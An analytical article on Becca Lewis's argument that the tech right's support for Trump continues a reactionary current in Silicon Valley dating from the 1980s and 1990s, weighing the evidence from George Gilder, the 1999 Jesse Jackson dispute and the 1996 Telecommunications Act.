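# Becca Lewis on the right-wing roots of Silicon Valley

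## Who Becca Lewis is and what the Guardian essay set out to explain

Becca Lewis is a scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies online right-wing movements and the American technology industry's political history. On 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Guardian published her essay "'Headed for technofascism': the rightwing roots of Silicon Valley". The essay is about the tech right, meaning technology founders, investors and writers who openly support right-wing politics, most visibly since the 2024 US election. Lewis argued that their support for Trump grew from a politics already present in Silicon Valley in the 1980s and 1990s, whereas many commentators described it as a sudden conversion. She took the word "technofascism" from a 1990s journalist, and it means authoritarian politics that the technology industry leads or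 sustains.

This account of the essay relies on published reports, chiefly AlterNet's *'Technofascism'* and Newser's *Silicon Valley's Anti-'Woke' Drive Isn't an 'Anomaly'* (2025), and on Lewis's interviews. Lewis was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, and the essay drew on several years of her academic work, though AlterNet called her a reporter and Newser called her a Guardian columnist.

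### From YouTube to the early internet

Lewis earned a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she studied how political campaigns use digital media. She then joined Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Its profile of her, *Becca Lewis*, lists two reports among her work there, one on media manipulation from May 2017 and one on right-wing broadcasters from September 2018.

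The second report, *Alternative Influence*, mapped about 65 political broadcasters across 81 YouTube channels. They ranged from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists, and had from about 10,000 subscribers to 2.5 million, in the case of the talk-show host Joe Rogan. YouTube doesn't provide data on who appears as a guest on whose channel, so Lewis went through video titles by hand, and sometimes the videos themselves, for the fifteen months from January 2017, and followed each guest to their own channel. She found that a viewer could get from mild to extreme material in very few steps. For instance, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the white nationalist Richard Spencer had never made a video together, but both had made one with the YouTuber Carl Benjamin.

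Lewis thought these appearances mattered because hosts often introduced guests as friends, so some of the audience's trust passed to the guest. In one of her examples, the talk-show host Dave Rubin, who mainly argued for small government, interviewed Stefan Molyneux, a promoter of scientific racism, without seriously challenging him. A viewer who had never heard of Molyneux commented that he seemed extremely intelligent and that they would subscribe to his channel. Some audiences also rewarded more extreme material, and broadcasters then made more of it. Lewis conceded that further research was needed to establish how far guest appearances radicalise viewers. Her evidence that these appearances could lead viewers to more extreme broadcasters is solid, but she had little more than comments under videos to show how many viewers followed.

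Critics at the time put much of the blame on YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which suggests what to watch next. Lewis agreed that this was a real problem, but thought the broadcasters would still offer a path to extremism if YouTube removed its recommendations altogether, because they invited and promoted one another. In November 2024, she argued more broadly on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that changes to an algorithm can be worth making but cannot fix a problem that people brought to the internet. She said a highly ideological group had gone onto the early internet to attack media and schools whose ideas it opposed.

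If that is right, the next question is who those people were and what they wanted. Lewis studied this in her doctoral dissertation in communication at Stanford, and she described the research in The Ink's interview *Is the internet inherently illiberal?* days after submitting it in 2024. She said that right-wing think tanks of the 1980s and 1990s founded magazines and radio stations, were early users of the World Wide Web, and campaigned for technology entrepreneurs to control telecommunications. In her view, the usual picture of conservatives as attached to the past and indifferent to new technology was badly wrong.

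Dennis Prager links Lewis's YouTube research to her work on this older network, which the two already shared similar ideas with. Lewis had studied Prager University, the YouTube channel he founded to offer a conservative alternative to what schools teach, and he also appears on her 2018 map. She told Tech Won't Save Us that Prager had drawn on the ideas of George Gilder, the anti-feminist writer and technology forecaster at the centre of her dissertation, and had worked with some of the organisations that went online early. His career connects the two bodies of research through a person as well as through similar ideas, but it is not enough to support a general claim about Silicon Valley.

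Lewis also came to think that researchers, herself included, had paid too little attention to gender. In a 2025 Creative Process interview with the Stanford professor David Palumbo-Liu, she recalled that work on the online far right had mostly focused on white nationalism. She credited the sociologist Jessie Daniels with showing how race and gender were linked. As she followed particular figures, she concluded that gender was "the core of the worldview" and that their other positions stemmed from it.

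Lewis's own 2018 report supports her claim that anti-feminism has been neglected. It begins with a livestreamed debate about scientific racism and treats white nationalism as the endpoint of radicalisation. Yet anti-feminism appears throughout the material. The network's favourite insult, "social justice warrior", was first used to mock feminists, and in Lewis's sample path to radicalisation, a person takes up anti-feminist ideas before racist ones. It is harder to tell from such material whether gender is the root of the worldview or only the most common way into it.

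In 2022, Lewis served as an expert witness in the defamation case that parents of a Sandy Hook school shooting victim brought against the broadcaster Alex Jones. She was a dissertation fellow at Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research in the 2023–24 academic year, according to the institute's profile *Becca Lewis*, and received her doctorate in September 2024. She joined MIT as an assistant professor of comparative media studies in autumn 2025, and its catalogue still listed her in that position in August 2026.

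Paris Marx, the host of Tech Won't Save Us, had read Lewis's dissertation but could not share it with listeners in November 2024 because it was under embargo, and there is no public sign that the embargo has ended. Lewis is also writing a book, which This Is Hell!'s *How Technofacism is Rooted in Silicon Valley*, a February 2025 interview, describes as a study of reactionary politics in Silicon Valley and online. MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing's *New Faculty Bring Fresh Perspectives to Media, Technology, and Public Life*, which announced her appointment later that year, quotes her calling the start of work on the book "scary, but exciting" and gives no publisher or date. Outside readers can therefore check her argument against the published record of the 1990s, but not yet against the full research behind it.

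### The technology industry and Trump, 2016 to January 2025

The investor Peter Thiel caused a stir among his peers when he spoke for Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Shaun Maguire, all later associated with the tech industry's move to the right, supported Hillary Clinton that year, according to Fortune (2024). During Trump's first term, the industry's leaders prominently opposed his policies, especially on immigration, because their companies recruit from all over the world.

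By the summer of 2024, several of them had publicly changed sides. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) named Andreessen, Sacks and Elon Musk among the prominent donors to Trump's campaign. They backed him after he survived an assassination attempt and chose JD Vance, who had worked briefly in venture capital, as his running mate.

Musk spent far more on the election than most political donors do. In *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, Wright and Leeds-Matthews report from filings with the election regulator that about $250 million of that total went to America PAC, a political committee Musk formed for the election. More than $50 million went on the million-dollar giveaways he organised near the end of the race. After the election he joined the new administration to shrink parts of the federal government through the "Department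 of Government Efficiency", which he had helped set up.

On 20 January 2025, technology executives sat close to Trump at his inauguration, in seats that usually go to a president's family, former presidents and other honoured guests. Newsday (2025) identified Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google. Tim Cook of Apple and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok were also at the Capitol. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had given $1 million to the inauguration fund and co-hosted a reception for billionaire Republican donors.

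According to AlterNet's account of the essay, Lewis also pointed to Meta's decision to end its diversity programmes and permit more discriminatory and harassing posts. She cited Musk's remaking of Twitter into X too, in large part as an answer to what he calls the "woke mind virus". Newser adds Zuckerberg's praise of "masculine energy". These are better evidence of belief than attending the inauguration. Musk had funded a campaign and rebuilt a platform around his politics, whereas Zuckerberg and Bezos, both earlier critics of Trump, approached him after he had won. Attendance alone would not make Cook or Pichai a member of the tech right, since a chief executive may attend to protect a company.

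### A sudden turn or an old current

The phrase "tech right" is recent. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) traces it to a 2023 post by the writer Richard Hanania, who welcomed the rightward move of Musk, Sacks and Andreessen. It adds that the move shocked many observers, because 70 to 80 percent of Silicon Valley's political donations since the turn of the millennium had gone to Democrats. KQED's *Silicon Valley Elites Move Right, Embrace Trump* (2024) took Vance's selection as a sign that the region was "no longer the liberal stronghold it once was". Trump similarly said on the day of his inauguration that the executives had all been with Joe Biden and were now all with him.

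Some of this coverage treated the politics of a few rich men as those of the whole region. A writer in The New York Review of Books objected in 2024 to talk of a Silicon Valley "realignment". Biden had won more than 72 percent of the 2020 vote in Santa Clara County, a rough stand-in for the Valley, and the county had no Republican elected officials at county, state or federal level. Almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters still opposed Trump in the 2024 election, according to Fortune, and thousands of people rallied against him and Musk in San Jose in the spring of 2025. The change was in the open allegiance of some founders and investors, whose politics Lewis set out to explain.

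Lewis argued that the tech right of 2024 and 2025 continues an old current in Silicon Valley and is not a sudden change. This claim is the continuity thesis. The industry's liberal reputation was "often undeserved", she wrote, and its reactionary foundations were "baked in almost from the beginning". According to AlterNet, the essay opens with a magazine lamenting on its cover that the technology business had gone soft, and a chief executive attacking a Black civil rights leader's call for a more diverse workforce. Lewis then tells the reader that these scenes date from the 1990s. She sees the men of 2025 as following "the same blueprint", and their politics as no "blip or an anomaly". Those politics had been there all along, she argued, and came into the open whenever somebody challenged the growing power of technology entrepreneurs.

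In 2018 Lewis used a key term in her work, "reactionary", to describe the YouTube broadcasters' opposition to feminism, social justice and left-wing politics in general. In her work on Silicon Valley, the word also means seeking to restore an earlier social order, above all traditional gender roles and the authority of strong individual men. Lewis told This Is Hell! that the industry's trouble with gender and race is usually explained by too little diversity and a good deal of implicit bias, but that she had also found fully formed ideologies that reject feminism and racial equality and hold that "strong, powerful, and individual men" should run things. Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, an essay that draws on her research, describes the resulting vision of the Valley as one of raw masculinity, unbridled capitalism and the sanctity of the nuclear family.

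Wanting to restore the past seems at odds with loving new machines, and Lewis thinks this is one reason people overlooked Silicon Valley's right-wing current for so long. On Tech Won't Save Us, she said people tend to assume technology is inherently progressive. They can accept that an invention may accidentally have reactionary effects, but find it harder to accept that some people deliberately build and use technology for reactionary ends. Enthusiasm for new technology as a means to socially conservative ends is called reactionary futurism. Lewis was still working on the idea after the essay, and used it as the title of her 30 October 2025 lecture in Canada, Western University's *Reactionary Futurism* (2025).

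The donation figures narrow the continuity thesis but do not refute it. Andreessen and Sacks supported a Democrat in 2016, so what continued cannot have been party loyalty. It would have to be a belief about who ought to hold power, one that a founder could hold while donating to Democrats and that turned into Republican politics only later. Lewis therefore needs evidence that such a belief was circulating in Silicon Valley decades before 2024, and she finds it first in George Gilder's writings.

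## The entrepreneur as a male moral leader

George Gilder warned readers in the 1970s that unmarried men endangered civilisation, and in the 1990s he told them which telecommunications companies would change the world. Lewis thinks one belief connects the two: that the male business founder is society's chief source of progress and morality. This is the entrepreneur ideal, and her argument runs from it to the tech right in four steps:

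1. Gilder's anti-feminism of the 1970s, his economics of the 1980s and his technology writing of the 1990s form one ideology.
2. That ideology shaped how Silicon Valley saw its founders.
3. Its reactionary side becomes visible when somebody challenges the founders' power.
4. The technology leaders of 2025 repeat the pattern.

### From the breadwinner to the founder

Gilder was born in 1939 into an old New England family. His father died in the Second World War. Rivlin (2002) reported in *The Madness of King George*, a profile for Wired, that David Rockefeller, his father's college roommate, got Gilder into Exeter and Harvard. Gilder began as a moderate Republican, and his first book attacked the party's Goldwater wing. By the early 1970s the conservative editor William F. Buckley had begun supporting him and, as Lewis told The Creative Process, Gilder had decided to become America's number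 one anti-feminist. He published *Sexual Suicide* in 1973. He became the country's best-known defender of marriage, though Time described him as a shy bachelor of 35.

*Men and Marriage* (Gilder, 2023), the latest printing of a revised edition from 1986, rests on a claim that few would expect from an anti-feminist, that "the sexual superiority of women" is the prime fact of life. Gilder argues that women have a natural tie to the future because they conceive, bear and nurse children, while men lack one because fatherhood is a product of marriage and custom. Left alone, men wander, fight and chase brief pleasures, so society has to give them a role that makes them women's equals. Physical strength once gave them that role, but in a civilised society earning does, or as Gilder puts it, "Money replaces muscle." In his view, a woman who competes with men for wages therefore weakens what binds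 men to families. Kirkus Reviews described much the same argument in 1973, so Gilder did not add it later to suit his economics.

If a wage binds a man to his family, a welfare payment to the mother can undo the bond. Gilder's 1978 book *Visible Man* argued that liberal social policies made poverty worse, according to Christianity Today's *Where Capitalism and Christianity Meet*. In *Wealth and Poverty*, Gilder (1981) made the argument in economic terms. He cited a University of Wisconsin study in which husbands worked 50 percent harder than bachelors of similar age, education and skills, and he attributed the whole difference to marriage. The figures cannot show that, because hard-working men may be more likely to marry. He concluded that any serious programme against poverty must first "strengthen the male role in poor families", and that the poor chose leisure because the state paid them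 to.

Lewis told Tech Won't Save Us that Gilder blamed Black poverty on welfare, which he thought supported Black mothers and left Black fathers restless and without a purpose. Gilder wrote that the problem was "neither race nor matriarchy", and that poor white people were refusing to work hard even more than poor Black people were. Yet his main example was Black neighbourhoods in the inner city, where he said single men in "ghettos" set the tone for the Black poor. He also warned that few things harmed achievement as much as believing the world to be discriminatory, which made complaints of racism part of the problem in his account.

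Lewis says Gilder's books turned from gloom to optimism at the end of the 1970s, after he married and returned to church. He saw business as the cure, because enterprising men would make welfare unnecessary and women could go back to the home. *The Revolution Is Coming, Eventually* (Hafner, 2003) explained that *Wealth and Poverty* also presented entrepreneurs as altruistic, because they succeed by serving other people's needs. In this view, the founder does for society what the husband does for his household. A piece on the website of the anti-feminist campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, also titled *Wealth and Poverty*, praised the book for this link between male providers and the creation of wealth. The book sold more than a million copies and made Gilder a leading voice for supply-side economics, the doctrine that lower taxes on work and investment bring growth.

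Gilder's move to technology is harder to explain from his earlier books. *Wealth and Poverty* had a chapter on the semiconductor industry, but he later admitted to Rivlin that he had based it almost entirely on one magazine article. He then spent years studying physics, partly at the California Institute of Technology, and published *Microcosm*, on the microchip, in 1989. He kept at least some of his family politics. In a 1994 article that Elon University quotes in its archive of internet predictions, he predicted that families would regroup around "silicon hearths" as work moved back into the home.

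Gilder continued to oppose feminism after he began writing about technology. He reissued his anti-feminist book in 1986, in the middle of his work on microchips, and the political philosopher Harvey Mansfield wrote in Policy Review's *Beauty and the Beast* (1987) that he "continues and expands his lonely opposition to feminism". Slate treated his technology writing as a fourth phase in his public thinking. Gilder's own explanations partly support that, although they are reasons for changing subjects rather than signs that his views had changed. He said he left anti-feminism after Time and the National Organization for Women named him Male Chauvinist Pig of the Year, "a triumph I could not exceed", and left economics because he doubted that he could match his bestseller.

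Lewis is right that Gilder's anti-feminism and his economics belong to one ideology, since he made the same case about men and marriage in both. His technology writing also treats the entrepreneur as a hero, but most of his readers in the 1990s wanted to know which kind of network would succeed, and that can't be predicted from a theory of marriage.

### What his readers took from him

Gilder reached Silicon Valley largely through the business press. After Steve Forbes's generation took over the family magazine in 1990, Forbes founded Forbes ASAP, a technology supplement sent to all of the magazine's roughly 800,000 subscribers every two months. Lewis says that almost every issue carried a long essay by Gilder. She also says that Upside, a Silicon Valley business magazine founded by two young admirers of Buckley, ran several cover stories about Gilder. We may learn more about the industry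 from Upside, although it was the smaller platform. Forbes sent ASAP to general business readers who had not asked for it, whereas, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Where Are They Now* (2005), magazines like Upside made most of their money from advertisements that technology companies aimed at one another.

In 1996 Gilder started the Gilder Technology Report, a monthly newsletter that cost $295 a year. Its last page listed the companies he thought had best adopted the coming technologies. Circulation rose from 8,000 to more than 70,000 by the end of 2000, and a company's share price could jump by over 50 percent within an hour of being added to the list. People called this the "Gilder effect". Forbes published the newsletter and split the proceeds with Gilder's company, and the publisher of Forbes ASAP praised his stock picks in a column without mentioning that arrangement. According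 to Capitalism Magazine's *George Gilder Shouldn’t Blame His Bungle on the Government* (2001), Forbes also boasted of the "Gilder effect" in its junk mail, so the phrase also helped to sell subscriptions.

None of this shows that readers shared his beliefs. Subscribers could buy a share because they expected thousands of others to buy it, whatever they thought about marriage, and half of them joined at what Gilder called the "hysterical peak" of the market. The two technology leaders who praised him to Rivlin didn't mention men, women or the family either. Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, credited Gilder with being the first to see what unlimited network capacity would do, and said he listened closely to him and then added five years. Halsey Minor, the founder of the technology site CNET, said Gilder had made the industry aware of the growth of telecommunications.

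The best evidence that Gilder influenced beliefs in the Valley comes from its own culture. Kelly, Wired's executive editor, wrote in his introduction to *George Gilder*, a 1993 interview for the magazine, that *Wealth and Poverty* had more or less set out the "loving embrace of high-tech entrepreneurs" that followed in the 1980s. Gilder appeared on Wired's cover in 1996, and Gerard, in *Creationism on the Blockchain*, describes him as a mentor to Kelly and the magazine in its first years. Kelly credited Gilder with an attitude to founders, which is close to what Lewis claims. But he didn't mention the breadwinner, and people could have adopted Gilder's admiration for entrepreneurs without his theory of the sexes.

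The historian Fred Turner, in *Don't Be Evil* (2017), traced the industry's faith in technology as a force for good to another source, the communes of the 1960s. Even admirers of entrepreneurs could reject Gilder's moral claims for them. The libertarian magazine Reason, in its review *Flawed Manifesto*, agreed with Gilder in celebrating Silicon Valley's founders but thought they worked seven-day weeks in the hope of becoming millionaires overnight. The magazine saw nothing wrong with that motive.

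In the crash, the companies on Gilder's list lost 75 percent of their value within about two years of the start of 2000, and his favourite, the undersea cable company Global Crossing, went bankrupt. Hafner reported that Gilder's newsletters had a combined 110,000 subscribers in early 2000, and that by 2003 only the original survived, with 8,500. Lewis agrees that his influence "really, really waned", and gives this as one reason people forgot him.

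Gilder's disgrace as a stock-picker need not have discredited an idea that others had already absorbed, and people may have done more than books to pass it on. Karpf, in *What Should We Have Learned from the Collapse of the New Economy*, argues that those who got rich off the crash became the new venture capital elite, "convinced of their own self-righteousness". That would explain their confidence without Gilder's influence. Gilder himself did not think he had won the Valley over, and in his 2018 book *Life After Google* he accused it of adopting a "neo-Marxist" ideology. This is awkward for Lewis's argument, though Gerard thinks Gilder's real complaint was that Google's billionaires did not do capitalism his way.

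### The 1990s fights over political correctness

In her third step, Lewis answers people who remember a friendlier Silicon Valley. One of them is Jonathan Weber, who edited a magazine about the internet business in the late 1990s and mourns that period's idealism in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* (2026). Lewis can accept that the idealism was real, because in her account the reactionary side showed only "whenever the growing power of tech entrepreneurs was challenged" (quoted in Newser). Her examples are the two scenes that open her essay: the magazine cover, which according to AlterNet lamented the "pussification" of tech, and the chief executive's attack on a civil rights leader.

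The cover story supports her on masculinity but is a poor example of a challenge to founders from below. A short later summary, *The Pussification of Silicon Valley*, says that it was about New Age sensitivity and an influx of East Coast business graduates who were changing how the Valley ran and financed companies. One passage complained about people who had never run a company or met a payroll. The story objected to managers and financiers, not feminists or civil rights groups. The author was Michael Malone, apparently the same journalist who warned of "technofascism" in that decade. If so, Lewis uses him both as an example of the reaction and as a source who warned against it, and someone could evidently like tough founders and still fear what they might do.

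AlterNet's quotation does not name the chief executive or the civil rights leader, but the description fits T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor and Jesse Jackson. In 1999 Jackson was pressing technology companies to hire more minority workers and appoint minority directors, and his organisation had bought about $70,000 of stock in some 50 companies to gain a voice as a shareholder. A San Francisco Chronicle study supported his case. It had found that Black workers made up 4 percent of employees at 33 leading Silicon Valley firms, compared with 8 percent of the Bay Area's workforce, according to *Silicon Valley Under Fire for Weak Minority Recruitment Efforts* in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

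Rodgers compared Jackson to "a sea gull that flies around leaving droppings" and said he needed "a punch in the nose", in remarks that The Mac Observer's *Reverend Jackson Goes To Silicon Valley, Meets With Jobs* reprinted from the Chronicle. He accused Jackson of shaking companies down for money and calling anyone who disagreed a racist. He also argued his case in a newspaper article, quoted by the partisan blog An Inclusive Litany (1999). He wrote that Cypress had 115 open positions and would welcome the résumés of qualified people it had ignored, and that Black Americans had earned only 1.2 percent of doctorates in engineering and computer science in 1995. Rodgers conceded that there was some discrimination in the Valley, but denied that racism was deeply embedded there.

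The insults fit Lewis's pattern well, in which a founder responds with rage when an outsider questions how founders use their power. The argument behind them resembles Gilder's view that talk of discrimination distracts people from effort, but it has nothing to do with male breadwinners. A person could also doubt Jackson's diagnosis without being a reactionary. When Jackson opened a Silicon Valley office, Salon's *Is the digital divide a black thing?* (2000) reported that a growing number of Black technology executives thought unequal access to computers was more about class than race.

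Most of the industry also behaved differently from Rodgers. On the day Rodgers was threatening to hit him in the nose, Jackson met Steve Jobs of Apple and managers from Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Cisco, and he dismissed Rodgers as someone "who doesn't represent Silicon Valley". The companies gave up little by being polite in 1999, but a later campaign got more out of them. Mother Jones' *Jesse Jackson Is Taking on Silicon Valley’s Epic Diversity Problem* described how Jackson addressed Google's shareholders in 2014, after the company had fought for years to prevent the release of federal data on its workforce's diversity. Google and other large technology firms then published such figures. After Jackson's death, Fortune (2026) called him instrumental in getting the industry to put diversity policies into practice.

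Lewis's "whenever" is therefore too strong. Challenges to founders' power brought out a reactionary response in some, but many others made concessions. The weaker claim still matters because it explains how reactionary views could exist in the Valley for years and attract little notice. But it becomes impossible to disprove if calm periods count as hidden reaction and angry ones as open reaction.

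### Resemblance and influence in 2025

Lewis's present-day examples closely match the older ones. Mark Zuckerberg's praise of "masculine energy" recalls the complaint that the Valley had gone soft, and Meta's decision to end its diversity programmes gave critics of diversity efforts what Rodgers had wanted in 1999. Lewis describes Elon Musk's "woke mind virus" as "the newest iteration of 'political correctness'". She told Tech Won't Save Us that articles from the 1990s would be "basically identical" to today's if one swapped the terms.

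That last similarity is real but not unique to technology. Conservatives across the United States attacked political correctness in the 1990s and now attack wokeness, so Musk could have picked up the politics behind the phrase almost anywhere. The phrase "the same blueprint" also leaves out the long period in which Meta built the diversity programmes it later ended.

Zuckerberg's remark fits Gilder's views less well than it first seems to. Gilder saw untamed masculine energy as the problem and thought men became useful when marriage disciplined them. He blamed poverty on places where "flamboyant and impulsive youths" set the example instead of responsible fathers. In Speaking Out of Place's *‘Genius’ Entrepreneurs, Technofacists, and Phobic Misogynists*, Lewis described the men she studies as wanting to "leave behind the messy physical flows of women's bodies" for a capitalism of male genius.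 That description fits Gilder's later celebration of entrepreneurs and weightless technology, but in *Sexual Suicide* he had argued that women's bodies made civilisation possible. Zuckerberg's boast about masculine energy in a company shares Gilder's esteem for men but leaves out the duties Gilder attached to it.

To show influence, Lewis would need a founder who knew Gilder or his work and took from it something he could not easily have found elsewhere. Marc Andreessen is her best candidate, since she says he worked quite closely with Gilder in the late 1990s. Gerard calls Peter Thiel a friend of Gilder's and a fan of *Life After Google*, but that book came out two years after Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention. On Tech Won't Save Us, Lewis connected Musk to the network through the lightly regulated internet it campaigned for, not through anything he had read. The only evidence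 of influence on Zuckerberg is resemblance.

The Christian publisher Canon Press reissued Gilder's *Men and Marriage* in 2023 with a foreword by the pastor Douglas Wilson, so his views on the sexes have found new readers among religious conservatives. Gilder (2026) does not mention Lewis in *Freedom and the Future*, a Claremont Review of Books essay reviewing a book on why economic progress stops. He treats tariffs and immigration quotas as obstacles to progress, which puts him at odds with two of Trump's main policies. He also regrets that the book contains so little about the collapse of population growth, a fear that goes back to *Sexual Suicide*. He still holds the position Lewis attributes to him on who moves society forward, crediting "intellectual elites and individual genius rather than government power" and calling progress "the fruit of inequality".

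## Natural hierarchy, private control of the internet and the charge of technofascism

Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in January 1995, spent part of the 1980s writing about colonies on the moon. According to Reason's *Future Tense* (1995), no other member of Congress had spoken at the World Science Fiction Convention when he addressed it in 1983. Lewis places him beside Gilder in the network whose politics she calls reactionary futurism. She told Tech Won't Save Us that his enthusiasm for technology was genuine. He also saw the internet as a way to bypass people he distrusted, including doctors, whom he thought too sympathetic to AIDS patients.

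The network wanted government to stay out of the internet. Lewis says its members saw government as a hierarchy imposed from above and expected "the natural hierarchies of the universe" to emerge once it was gone. This extends the entrepreneur ideal to communications, since it implies that an internet that founders run for profit will be more moral.

Gilder applied this reasoning to pornography. Lewis found religious conservatives who wanted deregulation for moral reasons, whereas the usual account of 1990s internet law sets a Christian right that wanted to ban online pornography against libertarians who defended free speech. Gilder thought that a few television networks controlled the media and filled it with secular and feminist ideas. Once anyone could become a producer, he expected morality to return and pornography to shrink to a tiny part of the internet. Lewis notes that this prediction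 was wrong.

### The Progress and Freedom Foundation and its unlikely ally

Gilder and Gingrich both had ties to the Progress and Freedom Foundation (PFF), a think tank founded partly to shape the law for the young web. In August 1994 it issued *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, a manifesto by Dyson, Gilder, George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. They argued that industrial society had replaced farming society and was now giving way to one based on knowledge. In their view, large bureaucracies belonged to the industrial age. The new society would be too complex for any central planner, they argued, because information costs almost nothing to copy and people can tailor it to their needs.

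They therefore argued that private ownership should be the rule in cyberspace, that antitrust law should replace the regulation of telephone and cable prices, and that cable and telephone companies should be free to join their networks. They thought government might shrink by half or more but would still be needed to define property rights. They also thought the transition would need more government activity than at any time since the New Deal.

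The manifesto does not mention natural hierarchies. Dyson and colleagues wanted policies that "spread power", and they rejected the idea that "bureaucracies and other elites" decide better than the average person. They accepted that competition would create "winners and losers on a massive scale" among companies and technologies. They also quoted a forecast that owners would control access to most places online, as they do to homes and shops. A reader can see a hierarchy of owners in that forecast, but it takes some interpretation. Lewis's claim fits Gilder, who praised inequality, better than it fits the foundation as a whole.

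PFF's ally was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group whose founders included Mitch Kapor and John Perry Barlow. Lewis relies here on Fred Turner, who traced the EFF's ideas to the 1960s counterculture. Its leaders hoped for decentralised communities without hierarchy, thought the internet would produce them naturally, and feared that government would get in the way. PFF wanted government out for nearly the opposite reason. A journalist of the time called the two groups "bedfellows of unimaginable strangeness". Barlow said Gingrich's culture was "literally at war with my culture", but that they had no disagreements about the net.

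Lewis suspects they were closer than they let on. Barlow was a Republican who had raised cattle, and he described the internet as a frontier for rugged men. The communes that inspired EFF had fallen back into traditional gender roles. Early internet advocates promised a "Jeffersonian democracy". Critics in the 1990s similarly pointed out that Thomas Jefferson's democracy served an elite who lived on other people's labour, as Tech Policy Press' *Thirty years on the Californian ideology is alive and well* recounts.

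On policy, however, the two groups were further apart than Lewis suggests. Dyson and colleagues quote a 1993 newspaper article in which Kapor and his colleague Jerry Berman wrote that the new network could be open to all if it was "properly constructed and regulated". Dyson and colleagues respond in the manifesto by asking whether incentives for such a network would harm the rights of people who were building closed ones. Both groups opposed a government-run network, but EFF wanted rules that stopped private owners from shutting others out, while PFF put the owners' property rights first.

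EFF was not united either. Garfinkel (1994) reported in *Cyberspace confrontation* that three of its top officials resigned in December 1994 after hackers and policy specialists fought over civil rights online. The alliance nevertheless continued into the next year. Barlow, Dyson and Toffler attended a summit in Aspen in the summer of 1995, where the organisers unveiled a paper on telecommunications reform. According to Elon University, when Wired asked Gingrich about the paper, he replied that "we ought to just liberate the market" and perhaps revisit regulation in 10 or 15 years.

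### What happened to the public lane

Both groups opposed Vice-President Al Gore's plan for an "information superhighway". Gore's father had been in Congress when it planned the interstate highways, and Lewis says Gore at first wanted government to build the new networks as public works too. In her account, he soon gave way to corporate interests, but public-interest campaigners kept asking for a "public lane", a share of the network set aside for non-commercial use. One draft law reserved about 20 percent of the network. Lewis argues that PFF and EFF helped remove such measures, and that Republicans could rewrite the legislation after they won the House in 1994.

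Trade newspapers and library newsletters from that year allow a check on the order of events:

- **March 1994:** The main bills in both houses offered non-profits reduced rates but rejected free reserved capacity, according to Current's *Bills offer reduced rates instead of free capacity on the infohighway* (1994).
- **June 1994:** Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill with the 20 percent figure. Behrens (1994), in *Inouye bill would reserve capacity on infohighway*, reported that dozens of groups supported it, from the National Education Association to the US Catholic Conference.
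- **August 1994:** The Senate Commerce Committee, with a Democratic majority, put the lane into its broader telecommunications bill but cut it to 5 percent. Non-profits would have to pay the extra cost of the capacity they used. Current's *Senate trims 'public lane' on infopike* (1994) added that the committee exempted cable systems, so the rule covered only networks that did not yet operate.
- **September 1994:** The broader bill's sponsor, the Democrat Ernest Hollings, declared it dead. He and Gore blamed opposition from the Bell telephone companies, according to ACRL's *Washington Hotline*, a newsletter for academic librarians.
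- **November 1994:** Republicans won the House.

Democrats had therefore cut the public lane by three quarters, and the bill containing it had failed, before Gingrich had the power to rewrite anything. Lewis also describes the 20 percent as a share of the internet, which makes the proposal sound larger than it was. Inouye's bill covered the capacity of telecommunications networks, set 20 percent as the upper limit and let the federal regulator require less.

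Lewis acknowledges the role of business. She called telecommunications lobbying "a massive, massive force" and said the industry funded some of the think tanks she studies. In an advertisement in Wired, PFF credited BellSouth, one of the Bell companies, with major support for a conference and thanked AT&T, Forbes and Wired itself. When a think tank and its sponsor want the same law, it's very hard to tell how much the think tank's ideas contributed.

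The election probably matters more for what came next. ACRL expected librarians to ask for the public lane again in 1995, but by then Republicans were writing the bills. The aim of the Senate's 1995 bill was "competitive and deregulated telecommunications markets". Even Gore's side had moved away from public works by then. His adviser Greg Simon warned that deregulation could bring back the robber barons of the 1890s, but he wanted competition as the remedy.

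President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. It let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets, and it raised the share of the national audience that one television owner could reach from 25 to 35 percent. It also kept some public-interest measures. The U.S. Senate's *Hearing on Spectrum Reform* lists better services for schools, libraries and hospitals, and a chip that let families block television programmes. Lewis is right that the Act was massively deregulatory, but she goes too far in calling Fox News its direct result. She reasons that Rupert Murdoch could now own both newspapers and television, but Fox News is a cable channel, and the Act left in place the rule against owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market.

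The Act also contained Section 230, which keeps online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post and protects them when they remove material. Lewis says PFF and EFF helped to establish it. She thinks people remember it as a free-speech measure and forget that it allowed businesses to run the places where the public talks. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote it. Gingrich opposed the Communications Decency Act, the rival attempt to restrict indecent material online, according to Elon University's *Gingrich, Newt*. His opposition fits Lewis's account of conservatives who preferred deregulation to censorship. But Section 230 also protects non-commercial sites such as Wikipedia, so it can't by itself explain why businesses came to dominate.

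The record supports a weaker claim than Lewis's. The network gave moral and intellectual arguments for a policy that telephone companies were already winning through ordinary lobbying, and after 1994 the Speaker of the House was an ally.

### Musk, Andreessen and Thiel

Lewis told the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that the network wanted to deregulate the internet "so that it could be run by entrepreneurs". She sees Elon Musk's Twitter, a public forum that one billionaire runs according to his whims, as that vision in practice and in many ways a direct result of the 1990s.

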